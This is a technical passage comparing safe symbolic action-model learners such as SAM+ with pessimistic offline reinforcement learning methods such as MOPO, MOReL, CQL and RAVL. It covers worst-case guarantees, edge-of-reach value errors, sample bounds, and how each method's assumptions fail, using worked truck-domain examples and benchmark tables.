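1/(1 − γ)² · √( K · ln(c|𝓜|/δ) / n ),

where |𝓜| is the number of candidate models and c is another constant. K measures coverage. For each candidate, divide its average squared error along π's path by its average squared error on the data, and let K be the largest of these ratios. If π spends half its time on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, K can be as high as 50, and the same bound then takes 50 times as many records as it would with K = 1. If some candidate matches the truth on all the data but is wrong on π's path, K is infinite and the bound is vacuous. That is the statistical counterpart of an action the logs leave unproven.

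*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that finding the maximin policy is NP-hard for general sets of models, even convex ones. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst probabilities in one state do not restrict those in another. A planner can then compute each state's value using the worst probabilities for that state alone.

The set of consistent action models is not rectangular, because one precondition governs an action in many states at once. It is still easy to handle because it contains a single model that is worst for every plan. MOReL's HALT model is likewise worst for every policy, but most sets of dynamics models contain no such model. Suppose an action moves the agent left or right, and the probability of left is between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst probability is 0.4 for a policy that needs to go left and 0.6 for one that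 needs to go right.

### Worst compared with what?

ARMOR, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, changes what the worst case measures. It takes a reference policy, such as the controller already in use, and maximizes the lowest value of

J_M(π) − J_M(reference)

over the models that fit the log well. The learner can always copy the reference, which gives a difference of 0 under every model. The policy it chooses must therefore have a worst-case difference of at least 0, so it is no worse than the reference in the real environment, provided that the true model is in the set. This holds even if the log contains none of the reference policy's actions.

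They illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. Ordinary maximin goes left because some models consistent with the log have no reward on the right. Under ARMOR's rule, the worst model for an agent that goes left is one where going right earns more. The agent can avoid doing worse than the reference policy only by copying it, so it goes right and gets the larger reward.

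The benefit depends on having a good reference policy. If the right end were empty, the same reasoning would still send the agent there, and it would give up the 0.1 on the left. This is why ARMOR's guarantee against other policies requires the data to cover the reference as well. So two worst-case rules can make opposite choices from the same log and the same set of models, which weakens the claim that there is only one rule.

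### Why a penalty is a softened worst case

Searching for the worst model for every candidate policy takes a lot of computation, so practical methods relax the problem. ARMOR's implementation replaces the limit on the set of models with a penalty. The adversary may use any model, but the penalty grows as the model's fit to the logged data worsens.

MOPO has no adversary. Its theory assumes that the learned model's error at each state-action pair is at most u(s, a). Yu and colleagues' derivation applies to every model within this distance of the learned one, so the penalized return is at most the policy's return under any of them. It is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case value, but it can be a very loose one.

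Suppose that γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so state values could lie anywhere between −100 and 100. The model predicts that an action leads to a state worth 10, but a tenth of the probability may belong to other states. If no state is worth less than 8, this error can lower the action's value by at most 0.99 × 0.1 × 2, or about 0.2. MOPO's theoretical penalty is 0.99 × 100 × 0.2 = 19.8, a hundred times as much. (The last factor is 0.2 because moving a tenth of the probability lowers one probability by 0.1 and raises another by 0.1.) The penalty is this large because it allows for a fall from the best conceivable state to the worst, regardless of which states the error could affect.

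A reward penalty gives the exact worst case when the dynamics are known and only the rewards are uncertain. If each reward could lie anywhere within λu(s, a) of its estimate, the worst reward is r(s, a) − λu(s, a) for every policy. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves more generally that adding a regularization term to the objective amounts to planning against uncertain rewards. MOPO subtracts the same penalty, but Yu and colleagues designed it for the opposite situation, in which the rewards are known and the dynamics are uncertain.

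### SAM+: a symbolic learner with probabilities

The clearest bridge between the two fields is SAM+, the algorithm that Juba and Stern designed for actions with random effects. It learns preconditions by the same rule as the deterministic learner. For effects, it learns an interval for the probability that an action makes a fact true when that fact was false before. Let n be the number of recorded uses of the action in which the fact was false beforehand. The interval depends on how often the fact then became true:

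- **Every time:** from 1 − ln(1/δ)/n to 1.
- **k times out of n:** k/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).
- **Never:** from 0 to ln(1/δ)/n.
- **No such records:** from 0 to 1.

If the effect failed with probability ε, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This bound equals δ when ε = ln(1/δ)/n. The interval for an unbroken run of successes excludes higher failure rates because they would give the run a probability below δ.

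If a gripper has picked up an object in all 50 attempts and δ is 0.05, the interval is about [0.94, 1], since ln 20 is about 3. A plan with ten such steps then has a guaranteed success probability of only 0.94¹⁰, or about 0.54, even though the log contains no failures. With 49 successes out of 50, the lower end drops to 0.79 and the guarantee for ten steps to about 0.09. Most of that drop comes from switching to the wider formula rather than from the one failure.

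These figures treat each interval separately. For all the intervals to hold at once with probability 1 − δ, Juba and Stern divide δ by twice the product of the number of facts and the number of actions. With seven facts and twelve actions, as in the truck world, 50 successes out of 50 give a lower bound of 0.84, and the ten-step guarantee falls to 0.17. Raising that guarantee to 0.9 would take 775 successes in a row for each effect.

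The models that fit inside all the intervals serve as the consistent models. Juba and Stern look for the policy with the highest maximin success probability, which is its lowest probability of reaching the goal under any of those models. They also give an estimate that takes less computation. For each sequence of events that reaches the goal, they multiply the lower ends of its intervals, then add up the products. The result is never higher than the maximin probability, so this single symbolic method includes both the exact rule and a looser bound of the kind MOPO uses.

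The deterministic safe learner is the special case in which effects can only have probability 0 or 1, so one success shrinks the interval to the single value 1.

SAM+ also has a version that resembles MOReL. Standard probabilistic planners need single numbers, so Juba and Stern use the midpoint of each interval and add preconditions that forbid an action wherever an interval is too wide. The model can still be slightly wrong about the permitted actions, just as MOReL's model can be about its known pairs. For plans up to a chosen length, it may overstate the chance of success by a factor of up to 1 + ε.

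Juba and Stern prove that with enough trajectories, the maximin success probability comes within ε of the demonstrator's success rate. The number they prove sufficient grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and facts, but the constants are enormous. For the truck's twelve actions and seven facts, with demonstrations averaging four steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴, compared with 3,630 in the deterministic theorem.

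### Effects that occur together

SAM+ assumes that each fact changes independently of the others, which is false even for a simple drive. Suppose the truck gets from A to B nine times out of ten and otherwise stays at A. The facts "truck at A" and "truck at B" always change together. A model with independent effects would give each change a probability of 0.9. It would therefore predict a 0.81 probability that the drive succeeds and a 0.18 probability that the truck ends up in both places or in neither.

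Deng and Juba's 2026 algorithm removes this assumption. Each action has a short list of possible outcomes, each of which may change any number of facts at once. The drive has two outcomes, "arrives" and "stays". If a constant limits the length of the list, the running time and the amount of data grow only polynomially. The learner permits an action only in states where its model of the dynamics is accurate, so it again combines a threshold with a best estimate. Deng and Juba also guarantee approximate completeness.

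In a 2023 workshop version, Deng and Juba said that this class of models captures the benchmark domains of stochastic planning. In the 2026 paper, they claim this for many of those domains. The restriction to short lists still matters. An action that moves ten objects independently has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and their representation would have to list each one, while SAM+ can describe the action compactly.

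### Why CQL fits poorly

The general argument about lower bounds applies to CQL because, with a large enough α, its estimate of a policy's value is below the true value with high probability. But the amount CQL deducts depends little on which models are inconsistent with the log.

With unlimited records of every action in every state, only one consistent model would remain, so the maximin policy would be the optimal one. SAM+'s intervals would shrink to points, and MOPO's u could fall to zero. But for a fixed α, CQL's penalty would not shrink, except in the variant that divides it by the number of records.

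CQL's penalty can be written as a worst case over rewards, because any convex penalty on a policy can. In the earlier two-action example, CQL deducts 2.25α from the policy's value. An adversary would produce the same deduction by lowering the first action's reward by 3.75α and raising the second's by the same amount. But this is not the worst case consistent with the data, because α and the recorded shares determine which changes the adversary may make, so it can alter even rewards that the data have established beyond doubt.

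CQL also differs from a worst-case rule in how it treats actions missing from the data. The rule gives such an action the lowest value that any model consistent with the data allows, whereas CQL gives it a value that depends on how the neural network generalizes.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove that several of the other methods learn policies that are nearly optimal for the recorded rewards, and also for certain reward functions that agree with them on the data and penalize leaving it. These methods include MOPO, MOReL, ARMOR and Uehara and Sun's method, among others, but CQL is not on their main list. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore approximately maximizes the recorded reward subject to the constraint of staying where there are data. A planner that uses a safe action model obeys a similar constraint exactly, since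 it may use only proven transitions.

If staying within the data is already good behaviour, a pessimistic method should do well even with the wrong rewards. To test this, the team trained about 16,000 policies, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In many Hopper and Walker2d logs, runs end when the robot falls, so the longer runs are also the better ones. On such logs, two methods proven to be pessimistic generally still learned to move well. CQL sometimes did too, but with wrong rewards it failed almost completely on all the Walker2d logs except the one from an expert.

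CQL may have failed because it fits the worst-case rule poorly, but its tuning could also be the cause. The experiments did not include MOPO, MOReL or ARMOR, so the only evidence that those three have the shared property is the proofs, which cover the idealized algorithms and not their neural-network approximations.

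## Do the methods guard against the same failure?

The worst-case rule defines the best policy for a given log, but a learner still has to find that policy. The search can go wrong even when the model contains no errors, so the comparison has to separate three failures:

- An execution failure occurs when an action turns out to be impossible or leads to an unexpected state.
- Model exploitation occurs when an optimizer chooses a plan because the model is wrong about it.
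- An uncorrected value is an estimate that other estimates rely on but that training never updates.

Each of these failures can occur without the others. A gripper that slips once in fifty attempts will sometimes fail even when the model is perfectly accurate. If a planner breaks a tie in favour of the false truck plan, the plan fails even though no inflated estimate led the planner to choose it. An uncorrected value estimate can ruin a policy even when all the model's predictions are right.

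### How a truck leaves its package behind

If the truck and the package are at B and the goal is "package at C", a classical planner using the safe truck model learned from both logs finds the plan to load, drive to C and unload. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 0.81.

Suppose Q-learning replaces the planner and trains on one-step simulated runs, each starting from a recorded state. One of these runs drives from B to C without the package. Neither log contains that move, but the model permits it and predicts the result correctly. The truck is then at C and the package at B. This state was not recorded, so no simulated run starts there and the learner never tries an action in it. A neural network may well rate unloading there at 1, because unloading at C is worth 1 when the package is on board. Driving off without the package then gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,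 which is higher than 0.81.

If the runs had been two steps long, the learner would have tried an action in the new state. The safe model permits no actions in that state, so the run would have ended in HALT and the estimate would have dropped.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) identified this failure in methods such as MOPO. If simulated runs start from recorded states and last k steps, a state is "edge-of-reach" when some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. (Their formal definition counts from step 1, but it should also exclude the recorded starting states, which do receive updates.) A simulated transition from s to s′ updates the value at s using the value at s′, and an edge-of-reach state appears only as s′.

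The problem resembles the one CQL was designed to solve, but it concerns unrecorded states instead of unrecorded actions. The policy chooses the actions in a simulated run, so the data cover them, but the run's last state may be new. An error at that state spreads backwards, shrinking only by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99 and five-step runs, about 95% of the error reaches the starting state.

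### Better dynamics, worse policies

If model error were the only problem, a more accurate model would improve the policy. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping the rest of the procedure. Without model error, every uncertainty penalty becomes zero, so methods that differ only in their penalties become the same algorithm. The table gives Sims and colleagues' scores for MOBILE, a successor to MOPO that penalizes disagreement about values within the ensemble. The last column shows RAVL, their own remedy.

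| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
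| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. This is true of Walker2d and two of the Hopper logs, but two of the HalfCheetah scores barely changed. In a separate test on a Walker2d log, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even though the researchers tried five values of λ. Because λ multiplies the uncertainty, increasing it can't help once the uncertainty is zero.

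They also checked whether model exploitation could explain the problem the penalties were meant to fix. With a learned model and no penalty, the Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward adds up to a discounted total of 100 times its size, so the model's rewards would have had to be about 10⁸ per step. The average rewards in the model were 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 on three logs, and the true averages were 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. A reward of 4 per step adds up to only 400, so the rest of the value came from something other than the model's rewards.

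This rules out inflated rewards as the source of the explosion. The model could still contribute to it, because a wrong prediction can also lead to a state that does not exist, whose value will be just as hard to correct.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a small artificial environment in which an agent moves on a plane and each action is added to its position. Simulated runs start inside a square, use the exact dynamics, and last 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 epochs of training. The policy then began to head toward places it had never tried, and after about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states and collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the rewards.

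Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used, and the agent learned the task. A practical method has no access to correct values, but the intervention shows that the estimates at these few states caused the collapse in this environment. As in the optimizer's curse, training steers the policy toward overestimates, but here they are in the value function, not the model.

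### RAVL, and why the old penalties worked

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on model uncertainty and trains several Q-networks. Each network fits the target

r + γ · (the lowest of the networks' estimates for the policy's action in s′).

At states where training has updated the values, the networks roughly agree, so taking the lowest estimate changes little. At edge-of-reach states they tend to disagree, so taking the lowest estimate is much more conservative. In the small environment, the disagreement was clearly larger at those states, and RAVL behaved much like the version with corrected values.

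In CQL's experiments, the lowest of twenty estimates could still be far too high. Ten networks were enough for RAVL on almost every log, and two differences may explain why. First, RAVL adds a term that keeps the networks diverse, borrowed from EDAC, a method that uses no dynamics model. Second, RAVL's simulated data also cover the policy's own actions, so the minimum is needed mainly for new states. The policy can therefore depart more freely from the recorded behaviour than it could under EDAC.

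With learned dynamics, RAVL averages 77.3 on the twelve walking and running logs, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. RAVL therefore comes close to the best penalty method on this benchmark without trying to detect model errors. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties mostly worked by accident. Model uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the log, and edge-of-reach states also lie far from the log, so penalizing uncertainty steers the policy away from those states too.

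The direct evidence for this overlap is modest. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three logs. The conclusion also depends on the benchmark. Sims and colleagues note that the dynamics models for it are highly accurate, and that other tasks may combine both problems. In their experiments with camera images, they kept a penalty on model uncertainty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

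### Which method blocks which failure

| Method | Execution failure | Model exploitation | Uncorrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action model with a classical planner | impossible if the assumptions hold | impossible if the assumptions hold | no counterpart |
| MOPO | possible | limited if u tracks the model's error | possible with short runs |
| MOReL | possible | limited if the detector works | largely avoided by long runs and HALT |
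| CQL | possible | no dynamics model to exploit | main target, for unrecorded actions |
| COMBO | possible | limited if α is large enough | not tested with true dynamics |
| RAVL | possible | no specific defence | main target, for edge-of-reach states |

A classical planner has no counterpart to the uncorrected value because it accepts a plan only after following it to the goal in the model. If it stops searching after one step without reaching the goal, it returns no plan rather than treating a guess about the last state as success. Many planners use a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, to decide which states to explore first. A bad heuristic can slow the search or lead to a longer plan, but it can't make the planner accept a plan that doesn't reach the goal in the model.

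Bootstrapping alone does not cause the failure either. Value iteration, a standard way to solve a small Markov decision process, also bootstraps, because it computes each state's value from its successors' values. It is reliable because it updates every state, including those successors. On the truck's HALT process, it would find the same plan as the classical planner. The safe model was the same in both cases, so the failure in the truck example came from training on one-step runs.

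This limits what the shared worst-case rule can explain. If the true dynamics are known, the maximin policy is the best policy, and a planner with the true action model can find every plan that exists. The offline methods in the experiment had equally good information about the dynamics and still collapsed, so on these logs their penalties had served a purpose that the rule does not describe.

CQL directly penalizes uncorrected values for unrecorded actions. Its updates use only recorded states, so edge-of-reach states do not normally arise, although they can if the log contains only fragments of runs. But CQL does not prove that a particular action will succeed.

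Sims and colleagues expect COMBO to fail as models improve, because its theory also assumes simulated runs of unlimited length. But their experiment covers only methods whose penalties vanish when model uncertainty does. COMBO still pushes Q-values down when the model is exact, so it may not collapse like the methods in the table.

### Short runs are the weak point, not the theory

The experiment is consistent with MOPO's theorem. With an exact model, u = 0 is a valid bound on the error everywhere, so the theorem guarantees that the policy with the highest penalized return over whole simulated runs is at least as good as any other. Yu and colleagues tell the user to find this policy by running any reinforcement learning algorithm "until convergence". Their implementation instead trains on short runs from recorded states, which can converge to a much worse policy. Sims and colleagues point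 out this gap between theory and practice.

Their account fits MOReL less well. They correctly list its penalty among those that vanish under the true dynamics, but MOReL does not use the short runs that cause the failure. Kidambi and colleagues shortened the tasks to 400 or 500 steps and simulated them at that length. A run that ends early goes to HALT, whose low value is fixed in advance, so the learner doesn't have to estimate what comes next. With an exact model, MOReL would amount to ordinary training in a correct simulator, so MOBILE's collapse gives no reason to expect MOReL to fail.

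Kidambi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that model exploitation is a problem in its own right. Policies they optimized without a safeguard could quickly get worse during training. The simulated runs were hundreds of steps long, so cutting runs off after one or five steps can't explain the decline.

Longer runs seem likely to help with edge-of-reach states, but they can also lower scores. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran MOPO with whole simulated episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Its average score on the twelve logs fell from 70.3 to 36.5. On one HalfCheetah log it fell from 73.0 to −1.0, because small prediction errors build up when each prediction becomes the input for the next. But on Hopper's medium log it rose from 62.8 to 104.2, as one would expect if short runs had been the main problem there. Which failure dominates therefore depends on both the length of the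 runs and the log.

Their own model accumulates less error because it can predict several steps ahead from one state and a sequence of actions, without feeding every intermediate prediction back in. With full-length runs and a penalty, it averaged 87.6. Long runs can therefore work well, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, since the new model also estimates its uncertainty better. On one Hopper log, the correlation between its uncertainty and actual error was 0.93, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary ensemble. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) goes further by learning to predict the state a policy will reach after any number of steps.

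### When cutting a run adds optimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* accepts the edge-of-reach problem as a separate failure and extends Sims and colleagues' analysis of how errors spread. Its method, NEUBAY, does not penalize uncertainty, so it relies on long simulated runs to keep values from growing too high.

Suppose a run lasts H steps and the value estimate at its end is wrong by ε. The error at the start is then at most

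(discounted sum of the errors made in the updates along the way) + γ^H · ε.

With γ = 0.99, 95% of ε remains after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. States near the end of the run still receive most of the error, but they make up a smaller share of a long run. The bound compares the estimate with the policy's value inside the model, so it doesn't cover errors in the model. A longer run relies less on the final value estimate and more on the model's predictions.

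NEUBAY therefore stops a run when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold taken from the log. With the threshold at the largest disagreement found in the log, the upper quartile of run lengths was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. Stricter thresholds shortened the runs and lowered the average score on the twelve D4RL walking and running logs:

| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the log | Average score |
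|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 |
| 99 | 45.1 |
| 90 | 22.5 |

Across all the benchmarks, the strictest threshold reduced the score to nearly zero on 16 datasets. In these failures, relying less on the model had increased overestimation, and the estimated values were far higher than the policy's actual performance.

MOReL and NEUBAY both stop a run where their models disagree. MOReL then assigns a low value to the rest of the run, so stopping early makes its estimate more pessimistic. NEUBAY instead uses the learner's own value estimate for the rest, so stopping early makes the result depend more on an estimate that training may never have corrected. An uncertainty threshold is therefore cautious only if the value assigned to the rest of the run is also cautious.

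The evidence that NEUBAY needs to cut runs short is less direct, because the paper avoids thresholds looser than the largest disagreement in the log. It shows that prediction errors grow along a run and that disagreement tracks them fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 on one HalfCheetah log. It also cites a test by Lin and colleagues in which very long runs helped most under a strong penalty and could hurt under a light one. Without a strong penalty, a learner has to keep its runs long enough to limit uncorrected values but stop them before the model's errors grow too large.

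## How the guarantees differ

These methods all have theorems, which bound different quantities under different assumptions. In the table, the demonstrator is whoever produced the logs, and δ and ε are small numbers the user chooses.

| Methods | Guarantee | Probability | Main assumptions | Comparator | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action models | Every plan works as predicted. The planner also solves all but a share ε of the new problems that the demonstrator can solve. | Plans work: certain. Problems solved: 1 − δ. | Fixed effects, a language that can express the true model, complete and correct logs | The demonstrator | Safety: any goal. Completeness: goals like those in the logs. |
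| MOPO and MOReL | The return is close to that of a policy that stays where the model is reliable. | Certain if the assumptions hold | MOPO: u is at least the model's error everywhere. MOReL: every "known" pair is accurate to within α. | MOPO: every policy. MOReL: the best policy. | One reward function at a time |
| CQL and COMBO | The policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value. COMBO also bounds any loss against the recorded behaviour. | 1 − δ | α is large enough. CQL also needs data on every action in every recorded state. | COMBO: the recorded behaviour | One reward function at a time |
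| SAM+ | Every permitted action is applicable. The policy reaches the goal with at least the calculated probability. | Applicability: certain. Calculated probability: 1 − δ. | Independent random effects, complete and correct logs | The demonstrator's success rate, minus ε | As for safe action models |

### Certain steps and average returns

In Stern and Juba's analysis, only the completeness guarantee is probabilistic. The safety theorem holds whenever every row of the logs is accurate, even if someone chose the logs to mislead the learner.

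Most of the reinforcement learning results hold with probability 1 − δ over the random draw of the logged data. With δ = 0.05, up to one log in twenty may produce a false bound, and the learner cannot tell whether it has such a log. Running the policy more often doesn't reduce this risk, because every run depends on the same log. MOPO's theorem has no δ only because it assumes a valid error estimate.

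SAM+ gives an intermediate guarantee. The actions it permits are certain to be applicable, but their effects are uncertain. When effects are deterministic, a single use of an action that leaves a fact false proves that the action does not make that fact true. Juba and Stern point out that this inference fails when effects are random, which makes strict safety unattainable. If an action has run 50 times without a particular side effect, SAM+'s interval for δ = 0.05 still allows that side effect a probability of up to 6%. Lowering that limit below one in a million would take about three million such runs.

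The reinforcement learning theorems also bound an average, and a policy with a high average return can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Suppose a delivery robot can earn a total reward of at most 1 per run, and a crash ends the run and subtracts C from the return. If C = 10, a guaranteed average return of 0.8 allows crashes in up to 2% of runs. Raising C to 1,000 lowers that limit to 0.02%.

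However, a higher price for crashes also loosens the guarantee. MOPO's λ has to cover the largest possible loss of value, so it grows with C. Let G be the return of some policy π that never crashes, and ε(π) the total uncertainty along its path in the model. With λ = γC, MOPO's theorem limits the learned policy's discounted crash probability P to

P ≤ (1 − G) / C + 2γ · ε(π).

The last term does not depend on C, so if ε(π) is 0.01, the theorem allows a crash probability of about 2% for any C. Discounting also makes late crashes count less toward P. For γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a P of only 0.0066.

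Pessimistic methods can also have guarantees about which states a policy visits. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner has a small discounted probability of ever leaving the data, a tendency they call a "survival instinct." If the log contains only safe states and some policy can stay within them, the learned policy will very probably stay within them too. To test this, they deleted every transition with a safety cost from a safety benchmark's logs and ran two pessimistic methods on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized method for each task, and costs were generally low except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

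In the symbolic theorem, "safe" means only that the plan will run as predicted. The plan may still leave a truck blocking a road, unless the goal or the action model rules that out. But the user can read the exact sequence of states in advance and reject the plan.

### Which parts of the data matter

A log usually covers some behaviour well and other behaviour badly. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that poor coverage need only hurt a pessimistic learner where it falls along the best policy's path. They consider tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

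Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. It estimates the value of each state-action pair from the log, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), cuts off impossible values, and chooses the action with the highest result. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for all pairs and steps at once. If it is, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most

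J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + Γ(s₂, a₂) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)],

where the states and actions are the ones that π* meets in the real environment.

The proof splits the shortfall into parts. Let ι(s, a) be the amount by which the learner underestimates a pair, given its own estimates for the next step. The shortfall is then at most

(expected sum of ι along π*'s path) − (expected sum of ι along π̂'s path).

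Without a penalty, the second sum can be very negative, because the same data determine both the errors and the policy, so the policy favors overestimated pairs. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, and it is another instance of the optimizer's curse. Subtracting Γ makes every ι at least 0, so the second sum can only reduce the shortfall. The first sum adds at most 2Γ per step.

A choice among 100 actions illustrates the benefit. The best action is worth 1 and has 400 rewards in the log. The other 99 are worth 0 and have one each. Every logged reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the 99 averages about 2.5, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate almost always picks a worthless one. For ξ = 0.05, a valid penalty is 4.07/√N for an action with N records. Subtracting it lowers the best action's score to about 0.8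 and the highest of the others to about −1.6. The bound on the loss is 0.41, and adding a thousand more actions with one record each would raise it only to 0.46.

Jin and colleagues' bound has the same form as MOPO's, but they also show how to calculate a valid penalty for linear Markov decision processes, in which expected rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of d known features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the log. When the log covers the best policy's path well, the loss is at most proportional to d^(3/2) · H² / √K for K trajectories of H steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors of d and H.

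Jin and colleagues call this guarantee "assumption-free" because it requires nothing about coverage and holds even if the person collecting the data chooses actions adversarially. But linearity is a strong assumption. Like the safe learner's language of preconditions, it turns evidence about some state-action pairs into evidence about others.

The symbolic completeness theorem assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the logged ones. The demonstrator's solutions to them will therefore mostly use actions and states that the logs cover, so the theorem doesn't include a measure of coverage. Stern and Juba allow any distribution, even one in which an adversary chooses the demonstrator's solution to each problem. Their learner doesn't have to be given the demonstrator's goal for each logged trajectory.

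If the distribution changes but no problem is more than k times as common in use as it was in training, the theorem still gives a weaker bound: the planner misses at most a share kε of the problems. A tenfold shift could therefore raise a 1% miss rate to 10%. There is no bound for a kind of problem that never occurred in training, but any plan the planner finds will still work. A pessimistic reinforcement learner also keeps a valid lower bound on its own return when coverage is poor, though that bound may be too low to be useful.

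The guarantees also use different comparators. If the demonstrator's solution fits the learned action model, an optimal planner returns a plan no longer than that solution, but the theorem does not guarantee improvement. Jin and colleagues compare with the best policy, even if nobody ever followed it from start to finish. Their learner can approach that policy when different trajectories cover different parts of its path.

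### Errors over a long plan

A safe action model predicts every step exactly, so a thousand-step plan is as reliable as a one-step plan. Approximate models need more data for longer tasks. Jin and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the task length, H, so a task twice as long needs about 16 times as many trajectories to keep the same bound on the total loss, or four times as many to keep the same bound on the loss per step.

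Juba and Stern's version of SAM+ for standard planners also needs more records before it permits an action if plans may be longer. With the truck's seven facts and twelve actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and plans of at most ten steps, the learner needs about 14,000 uses of the action in which the fact was false beforehand if the effect has looked deterministic so far, and about 53 million if the effect sometimes fails. Doubling the maximum plan length doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

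Numeric planning allows small errors in quantities such as fuel. In their 2023 paper on the numeric learner, Mordoch and colleagues call a model ε-safe if it permits an action only in states where the action is possible and predicts a next state within ε of the real one. They claim that a plan's total error is at most ε times its length, "by the triangle inequality".

The claimed limit of 10ε on the error after ten steps holds for an action that adds a constant, such as 20 litres of fuel, but not for one that doubles a variable. If the model predicts 2x + ε where the real result is 2x, then after ten steps the real value is 1,024x and the prediction is 1,024x + 1,023ε. The error is about a hundred times the claimed limit.

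The triangle inequality actually gives

error after step n + 1 ≤ ε + L · (error after step n),

where L is the largest factor by which an action can increase the distance between two states. The claim holds if L is at most 1. For L = 1.1, the error can reach about 1,164ε after 50 steps, compared with the claimed 50ε. For L = 0.5, it never exceeds 2ε.

The problem also occurs when the effects only involve addition. If each step adds the current speed to a position and a constant to the speed, and the model overestimates both results by ε at each step, the position is off by 55ε after ten steps. Both this example and the doubling one satisfy the numeric learner's assumptions, because their effects are linear.

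Even a tiny error can make a plan fail. If the model predicts 10 litres of fuel when the truck has 9.99, a drive that needs 10 is impossible. The definition of ε-safety doesn't prevent this, because it compares the model with reality in the same state. By this point in the plan, the predicted and real states differ. A planner could avoid such failures by leaving a margin at every numeric precondition and at the goal.

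These gaps matter mainly when measurements are imprecise. The single-step result is correct. If the true effects are linear and the learned formula is within ε of every recorded result, it is within ε throughout the convex hull of the recorded states. In the 2023 benchmarks, the mean squared error of the learned numeric effects was zero to two decimal places in every domain. The later version, by Mordoch and colleagues, defines safety as exact agreement and assumes learning has no numerical error, so it does not need the claim.

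### When an assumption is false

More data can be dangerous for a safe learner if the data contain mistakes. One row with the truck in the wrong place was enough to bring back the false plan. If each recorded value has a probability q of being wrong, the learner deletes a given true precondition with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ after n uses of an action. With q = 0.001, this is 1% after ten uses but 63% after a thousand. A learner that averages over its records would usually become more accurate with more data, as random errors cancel out.

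Aineto and Scala observe that most research on learning action models over the past two decades has dealt with incomplete or noisy logs, and that research on safe learners returned to fully observed logs to study what could be guaranteed. Other learners, such as PlanMiner, accept noisy logs but do not guarantee safety.

A hidden variable can also make a "safe" truck model unsafe. Suppose a drawbridge on the road from B to C was down during both logged drives, and the logs don't mention it. The learned model's only precondition for this drive is "truck at B", so a plan that includes the drive fails when the bridge is up. More logs with the bridge down would not reveal the problem.

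The same bridge could undermine Jin and colleagues' guarantee, because they assume the next state depends only on the recorded state and action. If drivers took the road only when they could see the bridge was down, the log would show a perfect success rate for a drive that sometimes fails.

The assumed form of an effect can be wrong too. The numeric learner can handle polynomials, but a person must supply the highest degree. Suppose an action squares a variable and the person says that effects are linear. The line 4x − 3 exactly fits the two observations 1 → 1 and 3 → 9, so the learner adopts it. For x = 2, which is inside the recorded range, the line gives 5, but the real result is 4. A third observation would reveal the mistake, but the basic learner can permit the action after two.

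MOPO's bound fails when the ensemble underestimates the model's error. If the networks' predictions for loading from A nearly match and the penalty is only 0.05, the false truck plan's supposed lower bound is 0.95. The optimizer chooses it over the correct plan, which is worth 0.9.

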